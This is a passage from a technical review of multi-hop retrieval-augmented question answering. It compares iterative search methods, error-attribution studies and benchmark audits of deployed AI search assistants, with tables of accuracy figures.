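| IIRC | 21.2 | none | 10.2 | 2.5 |

On IIRC, searching step by step retrieved far more of the evidence for GPT-3 than searching once, but did not improve its answers. GPT-3 scored about as well with no passages, so it had probably learned many of the answers in training.

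Searching step by step doesn't always help. Wei and colleagues report results for GPT-4o-mini with five passages per search. On MuSiQue, IRCoT had a graded accuracy of 26.1%, compared with 29.0% for a single search. On HotpotQA, it was 3 points better than a single search. A-RAG, a newer system in which the model chooses between keyword search, embedding search and opening a passage, reached 44.9% on MuSiQue. Some of that improvement may come from the extra tools rather than the extra steps.

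Step-by-step methods also use more computation because they call the model several times per question, as *Panini* (2026) points out. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) tested a step-by-step system on HotpotQA with a 7-billion-parameter model. Limiting the system to one step lowered exact match by 7.1 points, from 53.2%, the largest loss from removing any component. Skipping the step that splits questions into sub-questions cut the average time per question from 5.6 seconds to 2.5.

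Extra searches help more on questions with more hops. In *SAG2* (2026), an open Qwen model could call a BM25-based search tool repeatedly, and made an average of 2.65 calls per MuSiQue question. Recall in the top ten was higher than with a single call to the same tool, by 2.9 points on two-hop questions, 6.8 on three-hop and 8.3 on four-hop. *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that the first extra search on multi-hop questions gave the largest gain, and that later ones added little or did harm.

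### Training a model to search

A model that has only been prompted may still write poor queries. Developers can train it on records of good searches, but *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) notes that such records are hard to collect in large numbers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them. The model tries many searches, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

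Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here x is the question and y is the whole record of reasoning, queries, retrieved passages and answer. The reward r is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how far the model π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Training skips the words in the retrieved passages because the model did not write them.

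The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gets no reward for a good search if its answer is wrong, and full reward for a lucky guess. But over many attempts, queries that find the bridge entity should lead to correct answers more often, so the model learns to write more of them.

Across seven test sets, four of them multi-hop, Search-R1 scored 41% higher than RAG baselines with Qwen2.5-7B and 20% higher with Qwen2.5-3B. All of them used the same retriever. These gains are relative, so a 41% gain would raise a score of 30% to about 42%. They also combine the effects of training and repeated searching, because the RAG baselines relied on prompting alone.

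Training of this kind does not guarantee that a model will keep searching or answer better. Search-R1-32B made fewer than two searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, and a 14-billion-parameter version did worse than plain RAG on questions about single facts in *LiveSearchBench*.

### FRAMES and its baseline

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) presented FRAMES, a set of 824 questions written by people. Each question needs at least two Wikipedia articles, and most need two or three. Many also require arithmetic or reading a table. The study's main result is that Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 0.408 without retrieval to 0.66 with multi-step retrieval, so the gain includes what a single search would have added. The table gives the model's accuracy in each condition.

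| What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No articles | 40.8 |
| Top 2 articles from one BM25 search | 45.2 |
| Top 4 articles from one BM25 search | 47.4 |
| Articles from five rounds of searches, with planning instructions | 66 |
| All the gold articles | 72.9 |

The gain over the better single search is about 19 points rather than 25. That is still large, and it brings the model within 7 points of its score with the gold articles.

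However, the step-by-step system could retrieve far more articles than the single search. In each of the five rounds, the model wrote five queries and BM25 returned ten articles for each, giving up to 250 articles in total, compared with four from the single search. Krishna and colleagues did not test a single search that returned 250 articles, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from better queries and how much from more articles. Retrieving more articles with the original query might have raised recall only slowly, since going from two articles to four raised it from 12% to just 15%.

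Without planning instructions, and with two articles per query, five rounds raised accuracy only from about 45% to 52%. The model often kept searching in the wrong direction. One question asks for the middle name of the US president who died on the same day of the year as Virginia Woolf. The model found that Woolf died on March 28, but then settled on Franklin D. Roosevelt and spent six of its eleven queries on him. It identified the correct president, Dwight Eisenhower, once the prompt included examples of well-planned searches. In the run that reached 66%, the prompt included such examples and an instruction not to repeat queries, but each query also returned five times as many articles, so the effect of the instructions alone is unclear.

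Gemini still got some questions wrong when it was given the gold articles, so better retrieval would not fix all the remaining errors. About 80% of those questions involved arithmetic, tables or a final conversion, such as writing a year in Roman numerals.

### Entities lost between sub-questions

Breaking a question into sub-questions can make the search worse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*, give the example of a second sub-question that reads "What was the home city of this author?" The model may have found the author's name one step earlier, but the query doesn't include it, so the retriever can't identify the author.

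The ChainRAG system looks for words such as "this" or "they" in each sub-question. If it finds one, a language model rewrites the sub-question using the earlier answers. The table gives recall in the top two results, in percent.

| Query | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | 55.5 | 57.5 | 54.7 |
| Second sub-question, as first written | 40.9 | 49.9 | 49.2 |
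| Second sub-question, rewritten | 58.8 | 54.3 | 61.8 |

On MuSiQue, recall for the second sub-question was at first 15 points below recall for the first, but 3 points above it once the query named the right entity. The passages for the second hop were therefore no harder to find with the right query. The initial queries had not named the right entity, and GPT-4o's sub-questions in the tests by Erker and colleagues often had a similar flaw.

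Rewriting queries improved ChainRAG's answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, removing the rewriting step from one version of ChainRAG lowered token F1 from 50.5% to 38.2% on MuSiQue and from 60.7% to 55.2% on HotpotQA. The loss on 2WikiMultihopQA was only 3 points, because many of its questions split into two independent parts that each name a subject. Zhu and colleagues also tested plain RAG with sub-questions but no rewriting. On MuSiQue, this raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 by 8 points but lowered GLM-4-Plus's by 8.

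Rewriting the next query depends on the earlier answer. If the model named the wrong author, the new query will be clear and specific but about the wrong person.

### Step-by-step search against gold evidence

Researchers usually treat accuracy with gold evidence as a rough upper limit for retrieval. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, found that step-by-step search can exceed this limit. They tested models on 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops, based on preprints, Wikipedia and the PubChem database. In the gold condition, the models received one passage for each hop, all at once.

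In the step-by-step search condition, the model could make up to five searches, each returning ten passages. After each search, it either answered or wrote a partial answer and a new query. It saw the ten latest passages in full, plus up to two from each earlier search. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gain from using step-by-step search instead of gold evidence in percentage points.

| Model | Reasoning model | No passages | Gold evidence | Step-by-step search | Gain over gold |
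|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 32.3 | 56.3 | 82.0 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 25.1 | 53.5 | 70.4 | 16.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | no | 37.5 | 68.1 | 84.5 | 16.4 |
| Mistral Large | no | 32.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 40.0 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | yes | 39.8 | 73.3 | 86.1 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 41.3 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 10.6 |
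| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 39.0 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 45.1 | 71.7 | 80.9 | 9.2 |
| GLM 4.6 | yes | 35.5 | 72.5 | 78.7 | 6.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | yes | 40.9 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 5.4 |

All eleven models did better with step-by-step search than with gold evidence. The gain averaged 15.4 points for the four non-reasoning models and 9.7 for the seven reasoning models. Mistral Large was an exception among the non-reasoning models, with the smallest gain of all eleven. With step-by-step search, it correctly answered many questions that it had got wrong with gold evidence, but it also got many wrong that it had previously got right.

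Astaraki and colleagues argue that the timing of the evidence matters. The model receives passages about one hop while it is working on that hop, records what it has learned and uses this to choose the next query. It can also drop an early guess when later passages don't support it. They suggest that this also keeps the model from being overloaded with text, but that part of the explanation is weak because the gold passages for a four-hop question total only about 750 tokens, while a model on its fifth search sees around 18 passages of up to 220 words each.

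### Extra computation or extra documents

The conditions differed in how much the models wrote before answering. GPT-4o's replies averaged 10 tokens with gold evidence and 449 with step-by-step search. To test whether this difference explains the gain, the researchers gave three models the gold evidence again and told them to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Gold evidence (%) | Gold evidence with reasoning (%) | Step-by-step search (%) |
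|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 |

Reasoning alone closed 78–85% of the gap. Most of GPT-4o's 25.6-point gain therefore came from letting it reason before it answered, which also helps explain why non-reasoning models tended to gain most. A difference of 3 to 4 points remained for each model. Longer output can't fully explain it, because the standard version of Claude wrote more with the gold evidence (910 tokens) than during the search (715) and still scored lower.

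Extra documents could account for the rest. Five searches can return 50 passages, compared with at most four gold ones, and some of the extra passages may define a term or state a needed fact more clearly. Astaraki and colleagues could have tested this by giving a model all the passages from its search at once, but they did not. They found that the questions rescued by step-by-step search were not concentrated among those with the longest gold evidence. This is further evidence against overload, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from additional passages.

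Step-by-step searches still sometimes missed hops or stopped too early. Among questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, accuracy was 77.9% when the search covered every hop and 49.2% when it missed at least one. It was 74.2% when a model stopped at the right point and 61.5% when it stopped too early. Harder questions may explain part of these differences. GPT-4o's second query left out the key entity from its partial answer 47.2% of the time. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as the model abandoning a weak first guess, but it could also be the lost-entity problem that Zhu and colleagues describe.

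All these results come from one chemistry dataset. In FRAMES, the planned search also beat the gold articles on numerical questions, but not overall.

### Evidence that the search never asked for

When a step-by-step search misses a passage, the cause may be the model's queries rather than the retriever. Wei and colleagues distinguish evidence that no query could have retrieved from evidence that the model missed because it never issued a query that would have retrieved it. They call the second problem search drift. The model forgets an unanswered part of the question, follows the wrong entity or keeps looking up facts it already has. The two problems look the same in the record of a failed search because the passage is absent in both cases.

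Testing cannot prove that a passage is unreachable, because nobody can try every possible query, but a passage that one search misses was reachable if another search finds it using the same retriever and collection. Wei and colleagues therefore kept the retriever, collection and model (GPT-4o-mini) fixed and changed only what guided the search, by adding a checklist to the baseline, A-RAG.

The system first searches with the original question. The model then uses the results to list the sub-questions it must answer, and marks one as the current target. Each new query combines the original question, the current target and a note on what is still missing. After each search, the model updates the notes and marks a sub-question as resolved if the evidence supports an answer. It must give a reason to drop a sub-question, and fixed rules outside the model prevent sub-questions or their supporting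 passages from disappearing. The model answers the original question when no sub-questions remain open, or gives a partial answer when it reaches the limit of 15 search rounds.

For the question about *The North Star*, the model with the checklist kept its search on Frederick Douglass, whereas A-RAG had pursued William Cooper Nell. A four-hop question was about the feast day in the city where a certain music company has its headquarters. A-RAG searched for "feast", "city" and "day" before identifying the city, and failed after 13 rounds. With the checklist, the model first identified the company as Universal Music Group and the city as Santa Monica, then searched for the feast there and answered correctly after six rounds.

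### Why total errors barely fell

Wei and colleagues tested both systems on 1,000 MuSiQue questions and assigned each wrong answer a single cause. The table shows the number of wrong answers with two embedding retrievers, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

| Cause | MiniLM, A-RAG | MiniLM, checklist | Qwen3, A-RAG | Qwen3, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
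| Reasoning error or premature answer | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Contained the reference answer but judged wrong | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| Total | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

With MiniLM, wrong answers due to missing evidence fell by 148, but the total fell by only 18 because reasoning errors and premature answers rose by 86, abstentions by 34 and disputed answers by 10.

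One reason is that the checklist helps the model search but doesn't help it judge what it finds. GPT-4o-mini still decides when an item is resolved, and it can accept a passage that doesn't resolve it. Once every item is marked as resolved, the search stops, even if a link in the chain is missing. Abstentions rise because an item still open at the search limit leads to a partial answer that states what is missing, where A-RAG might have guessed. Neither reply counts as correct, but the partial answer is less likely to mislead someone.

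Part of the shift also comes from how the researchers classified errors. If the checklist system marked an item as resolved while a needed passage was missing, they counted a reasoning error. A-RAG has no checklist, so when it answered without a needed passage, they usually counted missing evidence. If the checklist system made 52 errors when it had all the evidence, as A-RAG did, its other 86 reasoning errors were premature answers with evidence still missing. Counting those as missing evidence would raise its total from 234 to 320, compared with 382 for A-RAG. The checklist system retrieved more evidence, so it probably made more than 52 errors when it had all the evidence, and the comparable figure is likely between 234 and 320.

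The fall of 148 does not measure how common search drift is, because the two systems may have failed on different questions. The counts are also less precise because the researchers could match only 87.9% of MuSiQue's supporting paragraphs to passages in the collection.

The size of the overall improvement is uncertain too. In the main results with MiniLM, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, which implies 498 wrong answers with the checklist rather than the 533 reported in a separate error analysis. With the Qwen3 retriever, accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.8%.

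With MiniLM, the checklist system read 43% more retrieved text per question on MuSiQue and cost nearly twice as much, so the extra text may have contributed to its gain there. On 2WikiMultihopQA, both systems read almost the same amount, but the checklist system's accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 59.8% for the other system. The gain was similar with the Qwen3 retriever, at 13 points. On HotpotQA, where most questions have two hops, the gain with MiniLM was only about 1 point.

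Even with the checklist, evidence was hardest to find for the questions with the most hops. With MiniLM, missing evidence accounted for 37% of the checklist system's wrong answers on two-hop questions and 55% on four-hop questions. The retriever may be unable to find some of the missing passages with any query, while others may need a query that the model still did not write.

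## Error analyses of wrong answers

Three studies from 2026 examined retrieved passages and the model's steps to find out why RAG systems get multi-hop questions wrong, and they reached very different results. Zarrinkia and colleagues found the correct answer somewhere in the retrieved text for 77–91% of questions, and attributed 73–84% of errors to reasoning. In *StepGap*, Ji, Li and colleagues found that in about 80% of wrong answers, the first broken step was a search that returned irrelevant evidence. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu divided the failures almost evenly between passages that the search missed and passages that it found but that seemed to lack the needed fact.

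The studies used different retrievers and readers, and different rules for deciding what counts as a retrieval error.

| | Zarrinkia and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Mo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | KET-RAG, about 10,000 tokens from text and a knowledge graph | E5 embeddings, top 5 passages per search | BM25, top 3 passages per search |
| Reader | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
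| Sample | 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue | 82 questions from the same three sets | 6,401 hops from 2,417 MuSiQue questions |
| Retrieval error | The answer does not appear in the retrieved text | The first gap in the chain is irrelevant evidence | The gold passage for the hop is missing |
| Result | 16–27% of errors | 79% of first gaps | 30.7% of hops |

Zarrinkia and colleagues also had the easiest search. They searched only the paragraphs supplied with the 500 sampled questions, at most 10,000 for MuSiQue and 5,000 for each of the other sets. Ji and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia in their training runs, and presumably for the 82 questions too.

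### One question under three rules

Ji and colleagues give the example "Where did the designer of Peter and Paul Fortress die?" The designer, Domenico Trezzini, is the bridge entity, and the answer is Saint Petersburg. The fortress is also in Saint Petersburg, so a passage can easily contain the answer but no information about Trezzini's death.

Suppose that a model answers "Moscow". The table gives the cause of the error under each rule, depending on what the retrieved text states.

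| Retrieved text | Is the answer present? | Are all bridge entities present? | What is the first broken step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fortress is the citadel of Saint Petersburg | Yes, so reasoning | No, so retrieval | Hop 1, nothing on the designer |
| It also names Trezzini as the designer | Yes, so reasoning | Yes, so reasoning | Hop 2, nothing on his death |
| It also says that he died in Saint Petersburg | Yes, so reasoning | Yes, so reasoning | No evidence is missing, so reasoning |

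Only the third text answers the question, but the answer-present rule counts all three errors as reasoning failures. If the rule also requires the bridge entity, the error on the first text no longer counts as a reasoning failure. The error on the second still does, because the rule checks only whether the names appear, not what the text says about them. The passage that Ji and colleagues' model retrieved was like the second text.

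### When the answer is in the text

Zarrinkia and colleagues counted their errors again using the stricter rule, which requires every entity in the chain to appear in the text. The table gives the percentage of errors attributed to reasoning.

| Test set | Answer present, Llama 8B | All entities present, Llama 8B | All entities present, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84 | 78.8 | 70.9 |
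| MuSiQue | 73 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 80 | 58.0 | 46.5 |

The 8B model's answers are presumably the same in both columns, so only the rule changed. On 2WikiMultihopQA, this change raised the share of wrong answers attributed to retrieval from 20% to 42%. Reasoning was still the larger category in five of the six cases.

More errors are attributed to retrieval if a rule counts any missing gold passage as a retrieval failure. Wei and colleagues used roughly this rule in their study of search drift and attributed 66–69% of the baseline system's wrong answers on MuSiQue to missing evidence, and up to 81% on four-hop questions. Their system also differed from KET-RAG, so the rule explains only part of the contrast.

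High coverage raises the reasoning share by itself. If having the answer in the text did not affect a model's accuracy, the reasoning share would equal the share of questions with the answer present, which was 91% on HotpotQA, 77% on MuSiQue and 81% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Llama 8B's reasoning shares were only slightly lower. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it answered 32% of questions correctly when the answer was present and about 28% when it was absent, compared with 55% and about 23% for Llama 70B. The text therefore contained useful evidence, and the smaller model failed to use much of it.

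This analysis counts abstentions as errors. Llama 8B abstained on 52% of the MuSiQue questions, and these abstentions make up about two thirds of its errors there. Abstaining is the right response when the retrieved text contains the answer but not the information linking the question to it, yet the analysis classifies these abstentions as reasoning failures.

Changing the prompt but not the retrieved text is a better test of the reader's role. Zarrinkia and colleagues asked the models to write each question as a query in SPARQL, a language for searching knowledge graphs, and to fill in the unknowns from the text. This raised accuracy by 2 to 14 points. For Llama 8B on 2WikiMultihopQA, an ordinary instruction to split the question into sub-questions worked even better, raising accuracy from 31.4% to 52.6%.

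Choosing a prompt to suit each question and shortening the retrieved text raised Llama 8B's score to 64.8%, compared with 48.8% for Llama 70B without these changes. Better use of the same search results removed about half of the smaller model's errors. On MuSiQue, its score rose from 23.6% to at most 37.0%, a reduction of only about 18% in errors. More of the errors on MuSiQue may be reasoning errors that these prompts did not fix.

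The SPARQL prompt also cut Llama 8B's abstentions on MuSiQue from 52.0% to 20.6% of questions. Accuracy rose only from 23.6% to 28.8%, while wrong answers roughly doubled, from 24% to 51%.

### The first gap in the chain

Ji and colleagues' checker, also called StepGap, goes through a model's steps in order. GPT-4.1-mini checks whether each step is about the right entity and looks for a supporting quote in the evidence. A smaller model then judges whether the claim follows from the quote. The checker uses three labels for gaps:

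- A contradicted claim conflicts with the evidence, or the step asks about the wrong thing.
- Irrelevant evidence is about a different entity from the one the step needs.
- A missing bridge means that the evidence is about the right entity but does not establish the claim.

Qwen2.5-7B got 69 of the 82 questions wrong. The checker found no gap in 13 of these, so the 79% figure appears to apply only to the other 56. Irrelevant evidence would then be the first gap in about 44 questions, or 64% of all 69 wrong answers.

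The checker also found a gap in 12 of the 13 questions the model answered correctly, so finding a gap in a wrong answer doesn't show that the gap caused the error.

Counting only the first gap biases the analysis toward blaming retrieval, because each search comes before the conclusion the model draws from it, and reading errors after a failed search go uncounted. Irrelevant evidence can also result from a poor query rather than a poor retriever. The checker applies the "irrelevant evidence" label to any final answer that none of the earlier evidence supports, even if no search went wrong.

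The labels also depend on the checker. On the same model outputs, a stricter checker that used GPT-4.1-mini throughout labeled 62% of first gaps as irrelevant evidence, while one based on GPT-5-mini labeled 100% that way. StepGap's agreement with human labels was 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached 0.70 with each other when deciding whether a step had a gap.

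### Passages that seem to lack the fact

Mo and colleagues looked at individual hops, including those in questions the system answered correctly. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a sub-question at each step, and the passages from each search stayed available in later steps. They used MuSiQue's own sub-questions to check whether the search had found the gold passage for each hop. They also had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the passages gathered so far answered the sub-question, without showing it the expected answer.

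| Outcome | Hops | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage not retrieved | 1,962 | 30.7 |
| Gold passage retrieved, fact judged absent | 1,749 | 27.3 |
| Gold passage retrieved, fact judged present | 2,690 | 42.0 |

The judge's instructions include an example of an absent fact. The sub-question asks where Trey Parker was born, but the passage names him as a creator of *South Park* and gives no birthplace.

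The judge's labels also show that the answer-present rule can overstate the evidence. The expected answer appeared in the text for 59.8% of hops, but the judge considered only 49.1% of hops answerable.

The share of hops judged answerable fell from 68.5% at the first hop to 43.7% at the second, 30.7% at the third and 18.5% at the fourth. Early failures compound from hop to hop, but part of the fall may also occur because longer questions are harder from the start.

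*FAIR-RAG* (2025) reports a similarly even split for another system that searches repeatedly. Retrieval failures caused 32.5% of its errors, and in another 31.0% the generator gave a flawed answer despite having the right evidence. Most of the rest came from the system's reasoning steps.

### What a perfect retriever would leave

Mo and colleagues counted 3,711 hops as failures, and in 47% of them the gold passage was present but the fact seemed to be missing. They conclude that even a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of the failures unresolved.

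However, the 47% depends on counting passages that the system retrieved at other hops. If the gold passage has to come from the hop's own search, the number of such cases falls from 1,749 to 598, or about 9% of all hops. Mo and colleagues say that these cases stay at around 9% at every depth, which is inconsistent with their overall figure of 27.3%.

The 1,164 hops that the looser rule adds look like a labeling problem. The judge found the fact in only 13 of them, compared with 82% (2,677 of 3,275) of the hops whose own search returned the gold passage. Such a large difference is implausible if the judge received the gold passage in both groups. The judge may have received only the passages from the current hop, or the looser count may have included passages that the system retrieved later.

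By the stricter count, the 598 cases are 18% of the 3,259 hops judged unanswerable. A perfect retriever would probably leave more than 18% of them unanswerable, because some of the gold passages it added would also seem to lack the fact. If this happened as often as it does with the gold passages already retrieved, about a third of these hops would remain unanswerable.

Even a third may be too high, because the judge was strict. People checked 200 of its labels and disagreed with 16. In 12 of those, the judge had called a hop unanswerable when people thought the passages answered it. If the sample is typical, about 196 of the 3,259 labels are wrong in this way, and many of these errors may be among the 598 hops where the gold passage was present.

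Mo and colleagues also searched the rest of the collection for the apparently missing facts. For 97.7% of the MuSiQue cases, they found no passage that both contained the answer and stated the needed fact. This is hard to reconcile with the judge finding the fact in 82% of gold passages, unless the remaining cases are very unusual. If the facts are missing from the collection, the test questions are at fault, not the retriever or the reader. Experiments that supply the gold evidence have the same weakness.

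### Searching again and reranking

To see which failures better retrieval could fix, Mo and colleagues tried two changes. The first rephrased the sub-question and added three more passages. The second retrieved 20 passages, reranked them and kept the best three, so that the reader got better passages rather than more. They applied each change either at every hop or only where a small classifier, trained on the judge's labels, flagged a missing fact. The table gives accuracy in percent.

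| Test set and change | Before | At every hop | At flagged hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, extra passages | 51.9 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| MuSiQue, reranking | 51.8 | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| HotpotQA, extra passages | 48.1 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, extra passages | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.9 |

Reranking helped most on MuSiQue, by about 9 points. On three-hop questions, adding passages at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while adding them only at flagged hops raised it by 2.1 points. The unneeded passages probably acted as distractors.

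Where the gold passage had been missing, the extra passages raised accuracy by 8.6 points and reranking raised it by 25.3, so many of these failures were retrieval errors that better ranking could fix. Where the passage was present but the fact seemed absent, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. This small change does not prove that the fact was missing, since a reader model that failed to use it once could fail again.

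The reader also made errors when nothing seemed to be missing. On MuSiQue questions where the classifier flagged no hop as missing, the system got 31% of answers wrong, though some of these errors may come from gaps the classifier missed. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on records of its own successful answers raised accuracy from 48.1% to 51.6%, about as much as the extra passages did. The size of this gain is uncertain because the unmodified system scored 51.9% in another run in the study.

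### How far along the chain models get

In *AgenticRAGTracer*, You, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test to find which hop of a multi-hop question a model fails on. They started with questions about single Wikipedia documents and extended them one hop at a time, keeping the shorter versions. A model that answers the two-hop version but not the three-hop version has probably failed on the added hop. The test has 1,305 questions, each reviewed by three people.

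The table covers questions in which each hop depends on the one before. Depth is the average length of the longest version of each four-hop question that the model could answer. The last two columns give the average number of steps on four-hop questions.

| Model | 2 hops (%) | 3 hops (%) | 4 hops (%) | Depth | Steps when right | Steps when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 39.3 | 2.40 | 4.48 | 8.25 |
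| o4-mini | 66.2 | 48.7 | 34.5 | 2.11 | 4.72 | 7.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53.4 | 26.1 | 11.9 | 0.94 | 4.50 | 7.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.3 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 0.93 | 4.17 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 17.1 | 7.1 | 1.02 | 3.83 | 4.92 |

GPT-5 and o4-mini could typically handle the first two hops of a four-hop chain, while the other three models could handle only the first. The models answered the shorter versions as separate questions, so depth measures how much of the chain they could handle, not where a particular four-hop attempt failed.

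Correct answers took about as many steps as there were hops. When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, it had usually stopped early, while GPT-5 had usually taken about twice as many steps as there were hops. You et al. regard stopping too early and continuing too long as the main forms of failure. But a long search may be a result of failure rather than its cause, since a model may keep searching because it hasn't found a fact it needs. The step counts for DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-4o's correct answers are also unreliable, because each model got only six of the 84 four-hop questions right.

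You et al. trace most failures to a bad initial plan. In their example, the question describes a player who kicked a 27-yard field goal for the 2009 UCLA Bruins, and asks about the team the player faced in a "sixth career game-winner". The model should have first identified the player from the field goal. Instead, it included the sixth game-winner in the first search, and then planned to look up the player's first professional opponent, which is not part of the question. This early mistake affected every later step, but the example doesn't show how often this happens.

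They also suggest that GPT-4o did badly because it requested few documents per search, an average of 1.8 on the four-hop questions compared with 3.1 for GPT-5. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-3 requested 4.9 and answered only 10.7% of those questions correctly.

### Labels and causes

Labels applied after a failure may not identify its cause. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested this using three-hop MuSiQue questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly. They tampered with the evidence at one hop, for example by replacing it with irrelevant documents, and had the model continue from there. Sometimes it still answered correctly. When it failed, the researchers could check whether a diagnosis named the hop they had changed.

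One simple method for locating the fault behind a wrong answer picks the earliest hop whose passages lack the words of the final answer. Passages for early hops rarely contain the final answer, so the method picked the first hop in 96% of failures, wherever the fault was. It was right 91% of the time when the fault was at the first hop, but never when the fault was at the second or third.

A language model that read the whole record did better on the later hops, as did a method that repaired one hop at a time and checked whether the answer became correct. But both still found the right hop in only 25–48% of those cases. Both also had access to the correct answer, which a deployed system would not have. The samples were small, with 36 failures for the second hop and 21 for the third.

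Tracing a failure to the step that caused it is also difficult outside RAG. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reports that language-model judges reach at best about 14% accuracy on Who&When, a test that asks which step caused an AI agent to fail. Having people label individual steps instead is costly and often gives ambiguous results, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

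Rerunning the model after a repair can also make the wrong hop look like the cause of a failure. In another test, Pothuru and colleagues changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant passage at the second hop. Repairing one hop and leaving the others unchanged identified the right hop in 59% of the 51 failures, while repairing a hop and rerunning everything after it identified the right hop in only 14%. The researchers tried the first hop first, and rerunning everything after it probably replaced the altered passage too, so the first hop looked like the cause.

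## Studies of deployed search assistants

Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that more than half of 4,189 UK adults surveyed in September 2025 used AI to search the web. Researchers and news organisations have graded how products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions about current matters. These audits measure how often people get wrong answers, but they rarely show whether the search, the web page or the model was at fault, because companies usually hide the retrieved text.

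### CRAG and the products of 2024

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general topics. Some answers, such as share prices, change within seconds, but just over half never change. About 9% of the questions are multi-hop, such as "who acted in Ang Lee's latest movie?"

The researchers tested models on 1,335 of the questions, with and without retrieval from saved web pages and, in some conditions, knowledge graphs. They also put these questions to five commercial products, which ran their own live searches. In the table, correct answers include those with minor errors.

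| System | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B alone | 32.3 | 28.9 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 33.5 | 13.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 5 web pages | 35.9 | 28.2 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 50 web pages and knowledge graphs | 43.6 | 30.1 | 26.3 |
| Copilot Pro | 74.3 | 17.9 | 7.8 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 73.1 | 25.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini Advanced | 70.9 | 16.6 | 12.5 |
| Perplexity | 64.6 | 25.3 | 10.1 |
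| Meta SG | 62.2 | 16.0 | 21.8 |

The study's headline figures are 44% for simple RAG and 63% for the best product, Copilot Pro, but only the 44% includes answers with minor errors. Copilot Pro scored 74% when such answers were included. Even then the comparison is rough, because people graded the products, language models graded the simpler systems, and the products and the simpler systems searched different material.

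With simple RAG, GPT-4 Turbo answered more questions but was not more reliable. When it was given 50 pages and the knowledge graphs, its correct answers rose by 10 percentage points and its wrong answers by 17. Llama 3 did better, with correct answers up 8 points and wrong answers up only 3.

Some of the loss came from ranking. Yang and colleagues estimated that the top five pages contained the needed facts for about 69% of the questions, and that all 50 pages contained them for 85%. For over 30% of the questions, the answer was in the search results but was left out of the prompt because space was limited.

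Like the simpler systems, the products did worse on fast-changing facts, on lesser-known people and things, and on questions that required several facts or some calculation. People ask such questions less often than easy ones, so a typical user would have seen somewhat better results. When the researchers weighted the types of question by real traffic, the share of Copilot Pro's answers without errors rose from 63% to 70%.

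### Multi-hop questions put to Chinese assistants

*CRAG* does not show how much search added to each product, because search was always available. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese assistants with and without search, using the companies' official interfaces. The study tested ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Baidu's Wenxin on 50 three-hop and 50 six-hop questions, running Kimi and Wenxin both with and without extended reasoning.

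Search raised accuracy by about 9.5 points on average. Kimi and Wenxin gained relatively little because their searches often returned nothing relevant. The two assistants then declined to answer some questions they had got right without search. Doubao gained much more, which You and colleagues attribute to its ability to search several times and use the results selectively.

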